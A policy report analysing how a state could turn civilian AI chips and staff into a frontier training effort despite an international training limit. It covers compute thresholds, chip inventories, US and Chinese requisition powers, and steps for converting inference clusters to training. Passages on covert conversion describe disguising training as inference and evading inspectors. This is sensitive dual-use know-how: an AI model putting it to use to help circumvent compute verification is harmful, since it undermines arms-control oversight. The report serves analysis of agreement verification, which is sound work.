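# Civilian AI compute and talent as a base for rebuilding frontier AI under training limits

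## What training limits leave in place

A training limit forbids or restricts making new AI models above a stated amount of computation or level of capability. The chips, data centers, networks and engineers can continue doing commercial work, mainly running finished models for people and firms. The industry would therefore still have the equipment to produce a new frontier model, meaning one at or beyond the most capable level reached so far, if its owners or a government decided to try. The limit's value depends heavily on how fast they could do this and how soon other countries would notice.

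### The work that AI chips do

A large language model is a huge set of numbers, called parameters or weights, used to predict what comes next in a text. In pretraining, thousands of chips run the model on an enormous body of text, compare its predictions with the words that actually follow, and adjust the weights a little after each batch. Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks such as solving a mathematics problem or writing code, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Much of the chip time in reinforcement learning goes into producing the attempts. This is inference, which means running a model without changing its weights, and it is the same work a finished model does for its customers.

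Developers measure all of this in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as a multiplication of two numbers. A common rule of thumb, for a model that uses all its parameters on every token (a word or fragment of a word), is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

inference FLOP ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

Training a model and running it both consist largely of multiplying matrices, so the same chip can do either. Running a model forward takes two operations per parameter for each token, and training takes about four more to work out the corrections. Pretraining a model with 70 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens takes about 10^24 FLOP. Used for inference, the same compute would let that model process roughly 7 trillion tokens for customers.

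The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. The usual yardstick for speed is the H100, an Nvidia data-center chip that performs about 10^15 FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. A chip twice as fast counts as two H100-equivalents. A run's duration is its total FLOP divided by the product of the chips' combined peak speed and their utilization, the share of that peak they achieve in practice.

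### One proposed limit

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a detailed draft of a training limit. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and a technical body would coordinate the monitoring. No government has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues describe its numbers as best guesses.

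| Activity | Amount | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Any training run | Below 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Any training run | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, listed techniques only, written approval from U.S. and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Any training run | Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10^23 FLOP | Ban |
| A cluster of AI chips | Above 16 H100-equivalents | Registration within 120 days, in a monitored facility |

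The ban applies to every process that changes a model's weights, so a developer could not avoid it by moving work from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Operations count either at their 16-bit equivalent or in the format the chips use, whichever gives the higher total. The limit is stricter for existing models because by mid-2025 developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and published the weights of many of them. Nobody can recall published weights, so anyone who set out to rebuild would start with these models. Scher and colleagues think governments could still prevent large modifications to the weights.

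The proposal's upper threshold is below the training compute of models that were near the state of the art when it was written, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The threshold is low because no one can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Better algorithms have also cut the computation needed to reach a given capability about threefold a year, according to an estimate cited in the proposal. After three more years at that pace, 10^24 FLOP would be enough to reach a capability that takes 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP at the start. The proposal would therefore restrict research on training methods as well.

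The threshold of 16 chips follows from the time formula. At half of their peak speed on 8-bit numbers, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second. They would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. An owner of unregistered chips could therefore get to the reporting line in a week, but would find the forbidden size impractical. (Chips count as one cluster if they stand in the same place, exchange data between machines at more than 25 gigabits per second, or work together over a network.)

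A large commercial site with 10,000 H100-equivalents at that utilization would pass 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours. A run a hundred times larger would take about 117 days. These figures are idealized because they assume that the operator has already wired the chips for training and has working software and data. Still, a site of that size already has the raw computing power to exceed the limit, so enforcement depends on inspection.

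Under the draft, large data centers may stay where they are and remain privately owned, and their owners may keep running old models under observation. Manufacturers may keep making AI chips that inspectors can track. The technical body could allow training above 10^24 FLOP for uses such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, so some engineers would keep running large training jobs.

A panel of independent scientists gives good reasons for writing a limit this way in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief that does not state a UN position. Frontier models need a great deal of computing power, and the hardware is large enough to detect, can be counted, and is held by few companies, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. The panel also says that outsiders can verify how chips are divided between training and inference, either now or in the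 near future. But the features that help inspectors would also help a ministry that wanted to rebuild frontier AI, because it would know where the chips are and which companies to contact.

### Open rebuilding and covert conversion

A state's mobilization base is the civilian plant, stocks and skilled people it can turn to a strategic purpose at short notice. If AI chips, clusters and engineers all remain in commercial use, and rebuilding requires only reallocating them, a government could order a change of workload and wait for the training run to finish. If rebuilding also requires something that is missing, perhaps suitable networking, current software or recent experience of very large runs, supplying it will take time that simple estimates leave out.

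Latency is the ability to make a forbidden thing without having made it, as when a country can enrich uranium but has built no bomb. Reconstitution time runs from the decision to rebuild until a new frontier model is finished. Breakout time is the time a party would need to go from what an agreement permits to the capability the agreement is meant to prevent. For Scher and colleagues that capability is superintelligence, and they concede that nobody knows how far it is from the current frontier. Reconstitution time is easier to estimate because companies have already trained similar models. It could be much shorter than breakout time, or nearly equal to it if the next frontier model turned out to have the prohibited capability.

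A state could rebuild openly after leaving an agreement or after the agreement has failed. The draft tries to prevent this by requiring a withdrawing state to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, to hand over its registered clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently inoperable. A state that complied would leave with almost no mobilization base, so it would have little to reallocate.

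Compliance is doubtful, though, especially by the United States and China. Both would be initial members of the Executive Council, which decides by consensus, and the withdrawal article doesn't remove a departing member during its year of notice. Either country could therefore presumably block collective measures against itself. The other could then impose its own sanctions or, as a last resort, take the military action that a separate article permits. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and note that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted sanctions rather than give up its weapons program. A treaty can also collapse for all its parties, as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty did after the United States withdrew in 2019 and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by it. If an AI agreement collapsed this way, each former party would probably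 still have its chips, with nobody able to collect them.

In covert conversion, a state secretly moves chips, networks and staff from permitted work to a forbidden training run while the agreement is still in force, and files false declarations about their use. It might disguise training as inference in a registered data center that inspectors and cameras monitor. Or it might assemble unregistered chips and hope that foreign intelligence services miss them, though Scher and colleagues think those services could probably find sites as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

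Whether a state rebuilds openly or covertly, other governments care about how much warning they get, which is the reconstitution time minus the time before they notice. Suppose a rebuild takes six months. If the state rebuilds openly, its rivals have all six months to respond, plus any period of notice. If it rebuilds covertly and they find out after five months, they have one month left. Concealment probably also slows the work, because the state has to use fewer chips or route work around monitors, so a covert project may take longer but leave less warning. The draft's dispute procedure is consistent with this concern, since it gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself.

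How long a rebuild takes also affects whether rivals would keep to a limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. With leads that short, a government that expects its rival to switch over its data centers in a few weeks has reason to keep its own ready, or to leave the agreement first. A slow and conspicuous rebuild weakens that motive, since neither side has to react to every rumor. Fast rebuilding could steady an agreement only if the two sides can rebuild at about the same speed and the victim notices early, neither of which is safe to assume. Under those conditions, a cheat would gain little because the other side could follow at once.

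Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their own plan, which leaves chips in existence, might make breakout so quick that others have no time to intervene. If governments decommissioned both the chips and the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure, though that figure is a rough judgment. They keep the chips anyway because existing models are useful and because they are optimistic that strong verification and a will to enforce the rules would stop a rogue state. Readers who do not share that optimism have much more reason to worry about the mobilization base.

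### Where matters stood in late 2026

No binding international training limit was known to be in force in October 2026, though calls for one had been growing. In the 2026 conference version of their paper, Scher and colleagues cite a late 2025 statement in which tens of thousands of people asked for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public supports it. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the September summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping followed weeks of further calls for stricter regulation. AI companies also paused some of their own work during the year, but a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, and the pause binds nobody else.

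At the September summit, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", and to open a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The dialogue was to meet by November, according to the White House announcement reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said at the time he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. It also covers a November 10 speech in which U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the next talks, in Shenzhen, to cover testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgment in command. He did not present the talks as a negotiation over the size of training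 runs.

VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the incident channel was not yet operating in mid-November. The accord in that headline commits the United States and nine other countries to protect AI supply chains against theft, smuggling and disruption, which will make the industrial base more secure if it works. Stan's *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China’s Chen Xu says* (2026) reported on November 19 that members of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum were concentrating on safe deployment and responsible use.

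Chris McGuire, a former U.S. National Security Council official, thought September's modest results might already be close to the most the U.S.-China relationship can bear, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. No one has yet seen a country rebuild frontier training after a binding international limit, so estimates of how long it would take have to come from measurements of today's industry, small experiments, models and the record of other arms-control agreements.

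## The civilian stock of AI chips, its owners and the power to requisition it

A state that set out to rebuild frontier AI would take most of its chips from companies that already have them installed. The most detailed public count comes from Epoch AI, a research organization that measures trends in AI. According to its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chip designers had sold AI chips with the combined speed of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Fewer were running, because buyers need time to install them. About 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at that date if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in AI chips, reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and weeks by the end of the year, so 16 million looks like the better estimate.

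Both numbers are far larger than the quantities in the draft agreement. Scher and colleagues think the smallest site that foreign intelligence services could probably find would hold about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which is less than 0.1 percent of the operating stock.

### How Epoch AI counts the chips

Chip companies don't consistently disclose how many chips they sell, so the totals are estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) that account for the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity. The Nvidia estimates are the most reliable because they start from the company's reported revenue, and researchers can check them against its statements about shipments. For Google's own chips, called TPUs, the researchers work from the accounts of Broadcom, which supplies the chips. The Amazon estimates are the weakest because they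 rely on indirect evidence and a few analysts' reports.

The researchers' model draws thousands of random combinations of these uncertain inputs, and they report the median and the range that holds the middle 90 percent of results. For most individual chips, the top of the range is about twice the bottom. The 20 million is a central estimate and could easily be off by several million.

Epoch AI rates each chip by its peak speed on 8-bit rather than 16-bit numbers. This choice rarely changes the result, since most chips run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers. However, peak speed comes from a specification sheet, and two fleets with the same rating can differ a good deal in how well they train a model.

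The stock has also grown a lot since the end of 2025. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported that total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold over a year. If that pace held, cumulative sales would reach roughly 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, though this is an extrapolation. Broadcom shipped TPUs worth 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter alone. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. If growth continues, each year that governments delay a training limit would make the mobilization base about two and a half times as large.

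### Owners and locations

Epoch AI calculates that five American companies known as the hyperscalers for the size of their data centers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone has about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of that is in TPUs, with a 90 percent interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Chinese companies together own just over 5 percent of the world total. The remaining quarter or so belongs to SpaceX (which now owns the AI developer xAI), smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, and many other buyers.

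Governments also care about where the chips are. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records and production data that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips made there. In the spring of 2025, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* put about 75 percent of the combined performance of more than 500 large systems in the United States and 15 percent in China.

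Estimates for China vary mainly because they include different things. The 5 percent ownership share, a little over 1 million H100-equivalents, leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, which would be roughly a third of the total in the country. Aqib Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in the China-focused newsletter ChinaTalk, adds up shipments, smuggling, domestic production and the capacity Chinese companies rent from Western clouds, for a total of about 2.7 million. A colleague who hadn't seen his figure estimated how much compute China's AI services would need and got 2.8 million, though ChinaTalk concedes that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

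The gap between the two countries is visible in individual data centers. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee. Colossus 2 has about as much computing power as all the chips that Chinese companies had openly acquired by the end of 2025.

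### What the chips are doing

The companies that train frontier models use far more chips than they own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much compute five leading American developers had for research, training and inference in December 2025.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
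| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million, or 38 percent of an operating stock of 16 million. If only 12 million were running, the five would account for about half.

The OpenAI figure is fairly reliable. The company disclosed that its data centers could draw 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and the researchers converted that into chips using the mix of models Nvidia was selling. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a separate calculation, based on OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion, which gives 1.64 million. The Anthropic estimate relies on a memo that OpenAI, its competitor, wrote for investors. For Google and Meta, it is hard to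 tell how much of the parent company's fleet the AI lab gets.

Epoch AI can only partly divide this compute by purpose. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between serving users and research and development, which includes training. In 2024, a larger share went to research and development, mostly for experiments rather than final training runs. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training. The September data do not divide compute this way for the other three.

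A training limit would end or shrink much of the research that now uses half of OpenAI's chips. The company would presumably switch those chips to serving paying customers, since demand in 2026 was strong enough to raise the hourly price of AI chips by around 30 percent. They would be the obvious chips to switch back to training, because their operators have already used them for it. This could change over the years as companies replace old machines with equipment bought purely for inference.

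It is less clear how chips outside the five labs are used. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as business users of its own Gemini models. Google and Meta also use many chips to choose the posts, videos and advertisements that people see, and outside analysts thought this took about half of Meta's compute in mid-2025. The rest of the world's stock is probably used for smaller developers' language models, image and video generators, models whose weights anyone can download, and work in robotics and biology.

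### Owning, renting and controlling

Colossus 1 in Memphis has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. SpaceX owns it, but Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of it and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, so Epoch AI lists the site's owner and user separately. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that ownership itself can be complicated, because outside investors may hold a share of a data center and lenders may have taken it as collateral.

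A company that rents chips usually has operational control of them, meaning that it decides which jobs they run. But a developer's models can also run on chips that it doesn't control. Microsoft offers OpenAI's models to its cloud customers on machines that may equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. OpenAI probably can't move those machines to research, because Microsoft decides what they do.

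Operational control matters most for fast reallocation. A company that schedules its own jobs can stop serving one model and begin training another without renegotiating anything. A government that wanted chips quickly would therefore do better to approach Anthropic, which directs roughly a million H100-equivalents and employs people who train frontier models, than to gather the same number from thousands of Amazon's customers. Amazon could end those customers' contracts on government orders, but every displaced customer would notice.

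Ownership matters more when the tenant won't cooperate. The owner controls entry to the building and can cut off the tenant's access, so a government with authority over the owner can get to the chips without going through the tenant.

### What Washington could order

The main US law for requisitioning AI chips is the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law meant to make industry serve national defense. Title I lets federal agencies put priority ratings on contracts, which suppliers must then fill before lower-rated or unrated work, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's client alert *Defense Production Act Lapse*. Under the regulations, a company that normally sells the item must accept a rated order if it can meet the delivery date and the buyer pays its regular price.

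Cloud companies already sell chip time by the hour. An agency could therefore probably place a rated order for 100,000 chips for six months, and the supplier would have to push commercial customers aside to provide them. The same title gives the President a stronger power to allocate goods and services, under which officials can tell a company to set part of its capacity aside. Presidents have seldom used it since the Cold War. (An exception came in April 2020, when the Federal Emergency Management Agency restricted exports of masks and other protective equipment.)

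A priority order leaves the chips with their owner. The original Defense Production Act also allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. A section of the Selective Service Act still permits the government to take over, with compensation, a plant whose owner refuses certain orders for the armed forces. Without such a statute, a president has little legal basis for seizing property. The Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. The Defense Production Act's priority powers also do not oblige individual engineers to stay in their jobs.

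The government's power to make a developer train a model under the Act is less certain. The closest case so far is a dispute over the use of existing models. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms for military use of the company's AI. Officials threatened to invoke the Act and use the software without the company's agreement, according to people familiar with the meeting cited in Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) argued in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that the legality depended on exactly what the government demanded, and that the statute's ambiguities could help either side.

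By Friday the administration had apparently dropped the idea. Instead, it declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and banned its products across the government, a step that Lawfare thought had serious legal problems of its own. The episode left the Act untested against an AI developer, but showed that officials would consider using it within days of a disagreement. An order for chip time would have a stronger legal basis than an order for a new model, because cloud companies already sell chip time.

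The Act's legal status in late 2026 is uncertain. Most of its powers expire unless Congress renews them. Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) reports that in December 2025 Congress moved the expiry date to September 30, 2026. The Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a bill that would add five years. On October 22, after the expiry date, President Trump said he would invoke the Act to spend $150 million on fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*. That suggests Congress had granted an extension, perhaps in the stopgap funding law of early September, which GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* calls the Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act. But the fuel plan involves subsidies, so it doesn't establish that agencies can still issue priority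 orders.

A lapse would slow a determined government but not stop it. The Act was out of force from October 1990 to August 1991, throughout the Gulf War, and President George H. W. Bush relied on other statutes to get military orders filled first. The phrase "national defense" is also unlikely to be much of an obstacle. In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains that presidents of both parties have stretched the phrase to subsidize industries they favor. His criticism is also a reason to think that a president could apply the law to AI.

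### What Beijing could order

China's National Defense Mobilization Law, in force since July 2010, goes further as written. It allows the state to requisition "civil resources", a term that covers supplies, facilities and premises belonging to organizations or individuals, and that easily includes data centers. Owners must comply, and the state must afterwards return what it can and compensate them for direct losses.

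But the power to requisition depends on a decision to mobilize. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress makes that decision and the president issues the order, although the State Council and the Central Military Commission can take emergency measures first and report them to the committee. A formal mobilization could help an open rebuild after an agreement had collapsed, but foreign governments would see it at once, which would ruin a covert rebuild.

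For a covert project, Beijing would more likely use its influence over companies. The three large telecom carriers are state-owned and run substantial cloud businesses. Since 2022 the government has steered new data centers into eight hub regions under a plan called East Data, West Computing. In 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology set a goal of connecting the country's public computing centers under common standards by 2028. The stated aim is to let customers find and buy spare capacity anywhere in the country, but the network would also give officials a current inventory and a way to send jobs to many sites. Training one model across those sites is much harder than sending each a separate job.

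The US government has less of this information readily available. In 2023 the Biden administration issued an order that used the Defense Production Act's survey powers to require reports on very large training runs and clusters, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

### Chips in other countries

Around 18 percent of the compute sold since 2022 has gone to countries other than the United States and China. The host government has the most direct power over these chips, since it can send police to the building or cut off the electricity. The owner's home government can pressure the company's headquarters, which can usually manage the machines remotely, but only while the host tolerates it. American priority ratings don't bind suppliers in other countries, so the Pentagon has tried to cover them through supply arrangements with allied governments. Some of these arrangements rely on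 companies' voluntary cooperation.

A government is in the weakest position when its companies only rent the chips. Epoch AI explains that current American export controls generally allow Chinese companies to rent chips outside China, subject to restrictions on their use and checks against sanctions lists. These chips might help a covert project if the cloud company failed to notice what its customer was doing, but in an open rebuild the cloud company could close the account. ChinaTalk's figure of 2.7 million therefore overstates what Beijing could count on after a break with Washington.

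### A reserve fleet as a model

No government has publicly announced a standing arrangement to call up commercial AI chips in an emergency. The United States has had one for airliners since 1951. Under the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, airlines sign contracts that commit particular aircraft to the military, with at least four crews for each. Airlines in the international part of the program must pledge at least 30 percent of their suitable passenger aircraft and 15 percent of their suitable cargo aircraft.

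The military can call on the fleet in three stages, for a regional crisis, a major war or a national mobilization. Airlines have 24 hours to provide aircraft in the first two stages and 48 hours in the third. They operate the planes with their own staff, while the military assigns the missions and pays for them. In return for joining, airlines get access to the Pentagon's peacetime passenger and cargo business, and the government can insure the aircraft if commercial insurers withdraw.

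The arrangement has worked on a large scale. Airlines carried nearly two-thirds of the troops and about a quarter of the air cargo in the buildup to the Gulf War, partly before the call-up reached its second stage. The military activated the fleet again for the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and the evacuation from Afghanistan in 2021, when it asked for 18 aircraft, but it has never used the third stage.

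A similar contract for computing could set the clusters, the staff who run them, the price and the notice period in advance, and reward cloud companies with government business. If the five hyperscalers pledged 30 percent of their operating chips, they would commit about 3.4 million H100-equivalents. The contract would be faster than a priority order largely because it would already have settled questions that such an order leaves to negotiation or the courts. But a cluster that serves finished models may need changes before it can train a new one, whereas an airliner does the same job in war as in peace. A public reserve would also be provocative under a training limit, because other parties could reasonably ask why a government that had given up frontier training was paying companies to stay ready for it.

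### How much each state could direct

The estimates below start from 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. They apply the location shares for all sales since 2022, which may not exactly match the shares at that date. Assuming a six-month installation delay, the territorial figures would be a quarter lower. If the shares stayed the same, all of the figures would be roughly two and a half times as high by late 2026.

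No law or precedent establishes how much civilian computing a government would be willing to interrupt, so the assumption that half the chips stay in commercial service is only illustrative. The Chinese figures are much smaller than the American ones but still substantial. Epoch AI estimates that a lab with 1 million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of training runs at once on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

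| State and scope | H100-equivalents | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| United States: research and training compute of the five labs | About 3 million | OpenAI's even split holds for the other four, and all their chips are in the country |
| United States: half the chips on its territory | About 5.8 million | Companies obey priority or allocation orders; the other half keeps serving customers |
| United States: all chips on its territory | About 11.5 million | Congress grants wider powers, or every owner cooperates |
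| China: half the chips on its territory | About 0.8 million | Companies follow official direction without a formal mobilization |
| China: all chips on its territory | About 1.6 million | Formal mobilization; chips rented abroad are lost |
| All other states together | About 2.9 million | Each host controls only its own sites, and American companies own some of them |

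## Turning inference clusters to training

A government with authority over a million AI chips still has to get them working on the same job. Chips that serve finished models work in small, independent groups, each holding a copy of the model and answering its own requests. Pretraining uses thousands of chips on a single job, and they have to exchange corrections to the model after every batch. The chips may be identical in both cases, so converting a cluster mostly means changing the equipment and software around them.

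The closest precedent comes from Meta (2025). By late 2023 the company had two clusters of about 24,000 H100s each, and its researchers wanted a much larger one. Meta emptied five working data centers and built a single cluster of 129,000 H100s in them, "all in a matter of months". The comparison is imperfect because Meta had to clear out buildings to make room for the cluster. An operator whose AI chips are already in place could skip much of that work, though it might have less experience than Meta in building training clusters.

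A faster case went from training to inference. According to Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, Anthropic expected its May 2026 rental of Colossus 1 to give it more than 220,000 Nvidia chips within the month. Its compute chief expected to start serving Claude there "in the next few days", according to Upstox. SpaceX had built the site for training and, according to Elon Musk in The Tech Capital, had already moved its own training to Colossus 2. The handover shows how fast a site can change its tenant and software when the wiring is already good enough, but it is little evidence of how fast a site with weaker wiring could be converted.

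### One site, step by step

Suppose a commercial site serves finished models on 24,576 H100s. *Meta's H100 clusters* (Lockwood) describes a training cluster of the same size, with 3,072 eight-chip servers in 1,536 racks, which the operator could use as a target layout. At 40 percent utilization, the converted site would finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 118 days.

The operator first has to clear its customers' work. It can stop its own services immediately or send the requests to another site that has room. Outside tenants have contracts, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that either side can end that agreement on 90 days' notice, though a government order could presumably shorten this. Meta had to move live services out of its five buildings without users noticing an outage. Its vice president of engineering, Yee Jiun Song, calls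 taking down working data centers "extremely expensive" in *Meta Deploys Nvidia Clusters Across Five Data Centers* (Oladimeji, 2025).

Next, the operator regroups the chips. If they are all the same type and in one building, this mostly means changing the scheduling software, which could take hours. It takes much longer if the chips are scattered among other equipment. Meta moved thousands of racks, using redesigned loading areas, new robots and special packaging to speed up the moves, according to Song's account in VAST Data. Packing chips more densely can also overwhelm the cooling. Meta's older buildings have no central liquid cooling, so two racks holding 72 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips needed four more racks of cooling equipment beside them. Changing the servers can also take time. When Meta raised the power of its H100s to 700 watts, it had to alter the mechanical and thermal design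 and validate it again, according to Meta (2024).

Mixing chip types is another possible obstacle, because the faster chips have to wait for the slower ones at each step. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* attributes poor training performance at Colossus 1 to this. The site reportedly has 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s. Citing the brokerage Mirae Asset Securities, the article puts its utilization at 11 percent, against 40 percent or more at Meta and Google. The mixture can't explain most of that gap. A GB200 is about two and a half times as fast as an H100, so if every GB200 slowed to the H100's pace, the site would lose only about 12 percent of its combined speed. SpaceX could also have left the GB200s out and trained on the other 200,000 chips. If the 11 percent figure is right, software, networking or idle time probably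 accounts for most of the gap.

### Wiring the racks together

The network is the part of an inference cluster most likely to need new equipment. A server in an AI cloud typically connects to four networks, according to IP Infusion's *Networks for neocloud and GPU cloud operators*: one between the chips, one to storage, one to customers and one for management. Training depends on the network between the chips, while inference relies on the storage and customer networks, so an operator who never expected to train may have spent less on the links between chips.

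The software company Red Hat (2025) trained a model on H100 servers connected through ordinary virtual network interfaces, in which software handles the traffic. Training ran three times as fast when it switched to a faster network that gave the workloads more direct access to the network cards. Letting machines read each other's memory without involving the main processor added only a little at the model size tested, though Red Hat expects it to matter for larger models. An operator with the slower network could still train a model, but a run that takes four months on the faster network would take a year.

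Many inference sites will have better networking. VMware notes that large models such as DeepSeek-R1 often don't fit in one server with eight H100s, so operators spread each copy over several servers. For this, Red Hat's *Configuring RoCE networking for distributed LLM deployments* recommends direct chip-to-chip links of up to 400 gigabits per second, the same speed that Meta used in its training clusters. As models grow, serving them requires more of the equipment that training needs. However, a site might have fast links only within each group of 32 or 64 chips, with poor connections between groups.

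Connecting those groups means buying switches and laying cable. With one fast port per chip, the site would need 24,576 connections to the first layer of switches, and more above it. It wouldn't need full speed everywhere, since Meta's cluster had eight pods of 3,072 chips with only about a seventh of the full capacity between pods. Nvidia's *What Fabric Upgrades Should a Cloud Evaluate for GPU Clusters?* (2026) warns that conventional cloud networks can limit a large cluster's performance long before the chips do. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells the replacement networks, but Red Hat's measurement supports it.

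Meta's "matter of months" includes this work, but Meta does not give a separate time for each step. SpaceX built Colossus 1 in 122 days. Rewiring a site that already has its building, power, cooling and chips should take less time than that, provided the switches and cables are in stock. If they aren't, the schedule would depend on delivery times.

### Data, software and faults

Storing the training text is easy. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) reports that leading models in early 2025 used around 15 trillion tokens. At about four bytes per token, that is 60 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second link could deliver in under an hour and a half. Collecting and cleaning the text takes much longer, so a company that kept its old dataset would have a large head start.

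Saving the model during training puts a heavy load on storage. Operators regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the model and the training state, so that they can resume after a failure. A checkpoint for a trillion-parameter model is roughly 12 terabytes, which would take about 12 seconds to save at one terabyte per second, or 20 minutes at 10 gigabytes per second. An inference site mostly reads weights and seldom writes anything this large, so it may need faster storage to support training.

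The operator then replaces the serving software with training software. Copying the programs to every server might take hours, but getting them to run well at full scale takes longer. When Meta turned to large language models in 2022, its usual training job ran on 128 chips. Its engineers already had experience running training jobs, and they took a few weeks to reach 2,000 chips and then 4,000. The site in this example is six times larger. A team that had recently trained a frontier model could reuse its settings if it had the same type of chip.

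Fault testing matters because a single failure can stop a whole training job. On an inference cluster, a broken server takes down only one copy of the model, and the operator sends the request elsewhere. If each server fails once in three years on average, a training job on 3,072 servers would be interrupted about every eight and a half hours and have to restart from the last checkpoint, which is tolerable. But Meta reports that it had to reduce its rate of interruptions about 50-fold as it learned to train at scale. If the site started out 50 times worse, the job would stop every 10 minutes and make hardly any progress. The operator would have to keep running heavy test jobs until it had found the weak chips, bad cables and software bugs. Hardware that has served customers reliably for a year may still fail these tests.

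A site with uniform chips and a good network could plausibly start training within a few weeks. One that has to install a new network would probably need months, as Meta did. Both figures are judgments based on the steps above, since no operator has published how long it took to convert a large inference site to training.

### Which chips can train

Training takes more memory than serving. In a common training recipe, the chips hold about 16 bytes for every parameter, which covers the weight, its gradient, and the running averages used to compute the next update. Serving needs two bytes per parameter, or one if the operator stores the weights in 8-bit form. Before counting working space, a model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs 1.1 terabytes, or 14 H100s, for training and 140 gigabytes, or two H100s, for serving at two bytes per parameter.

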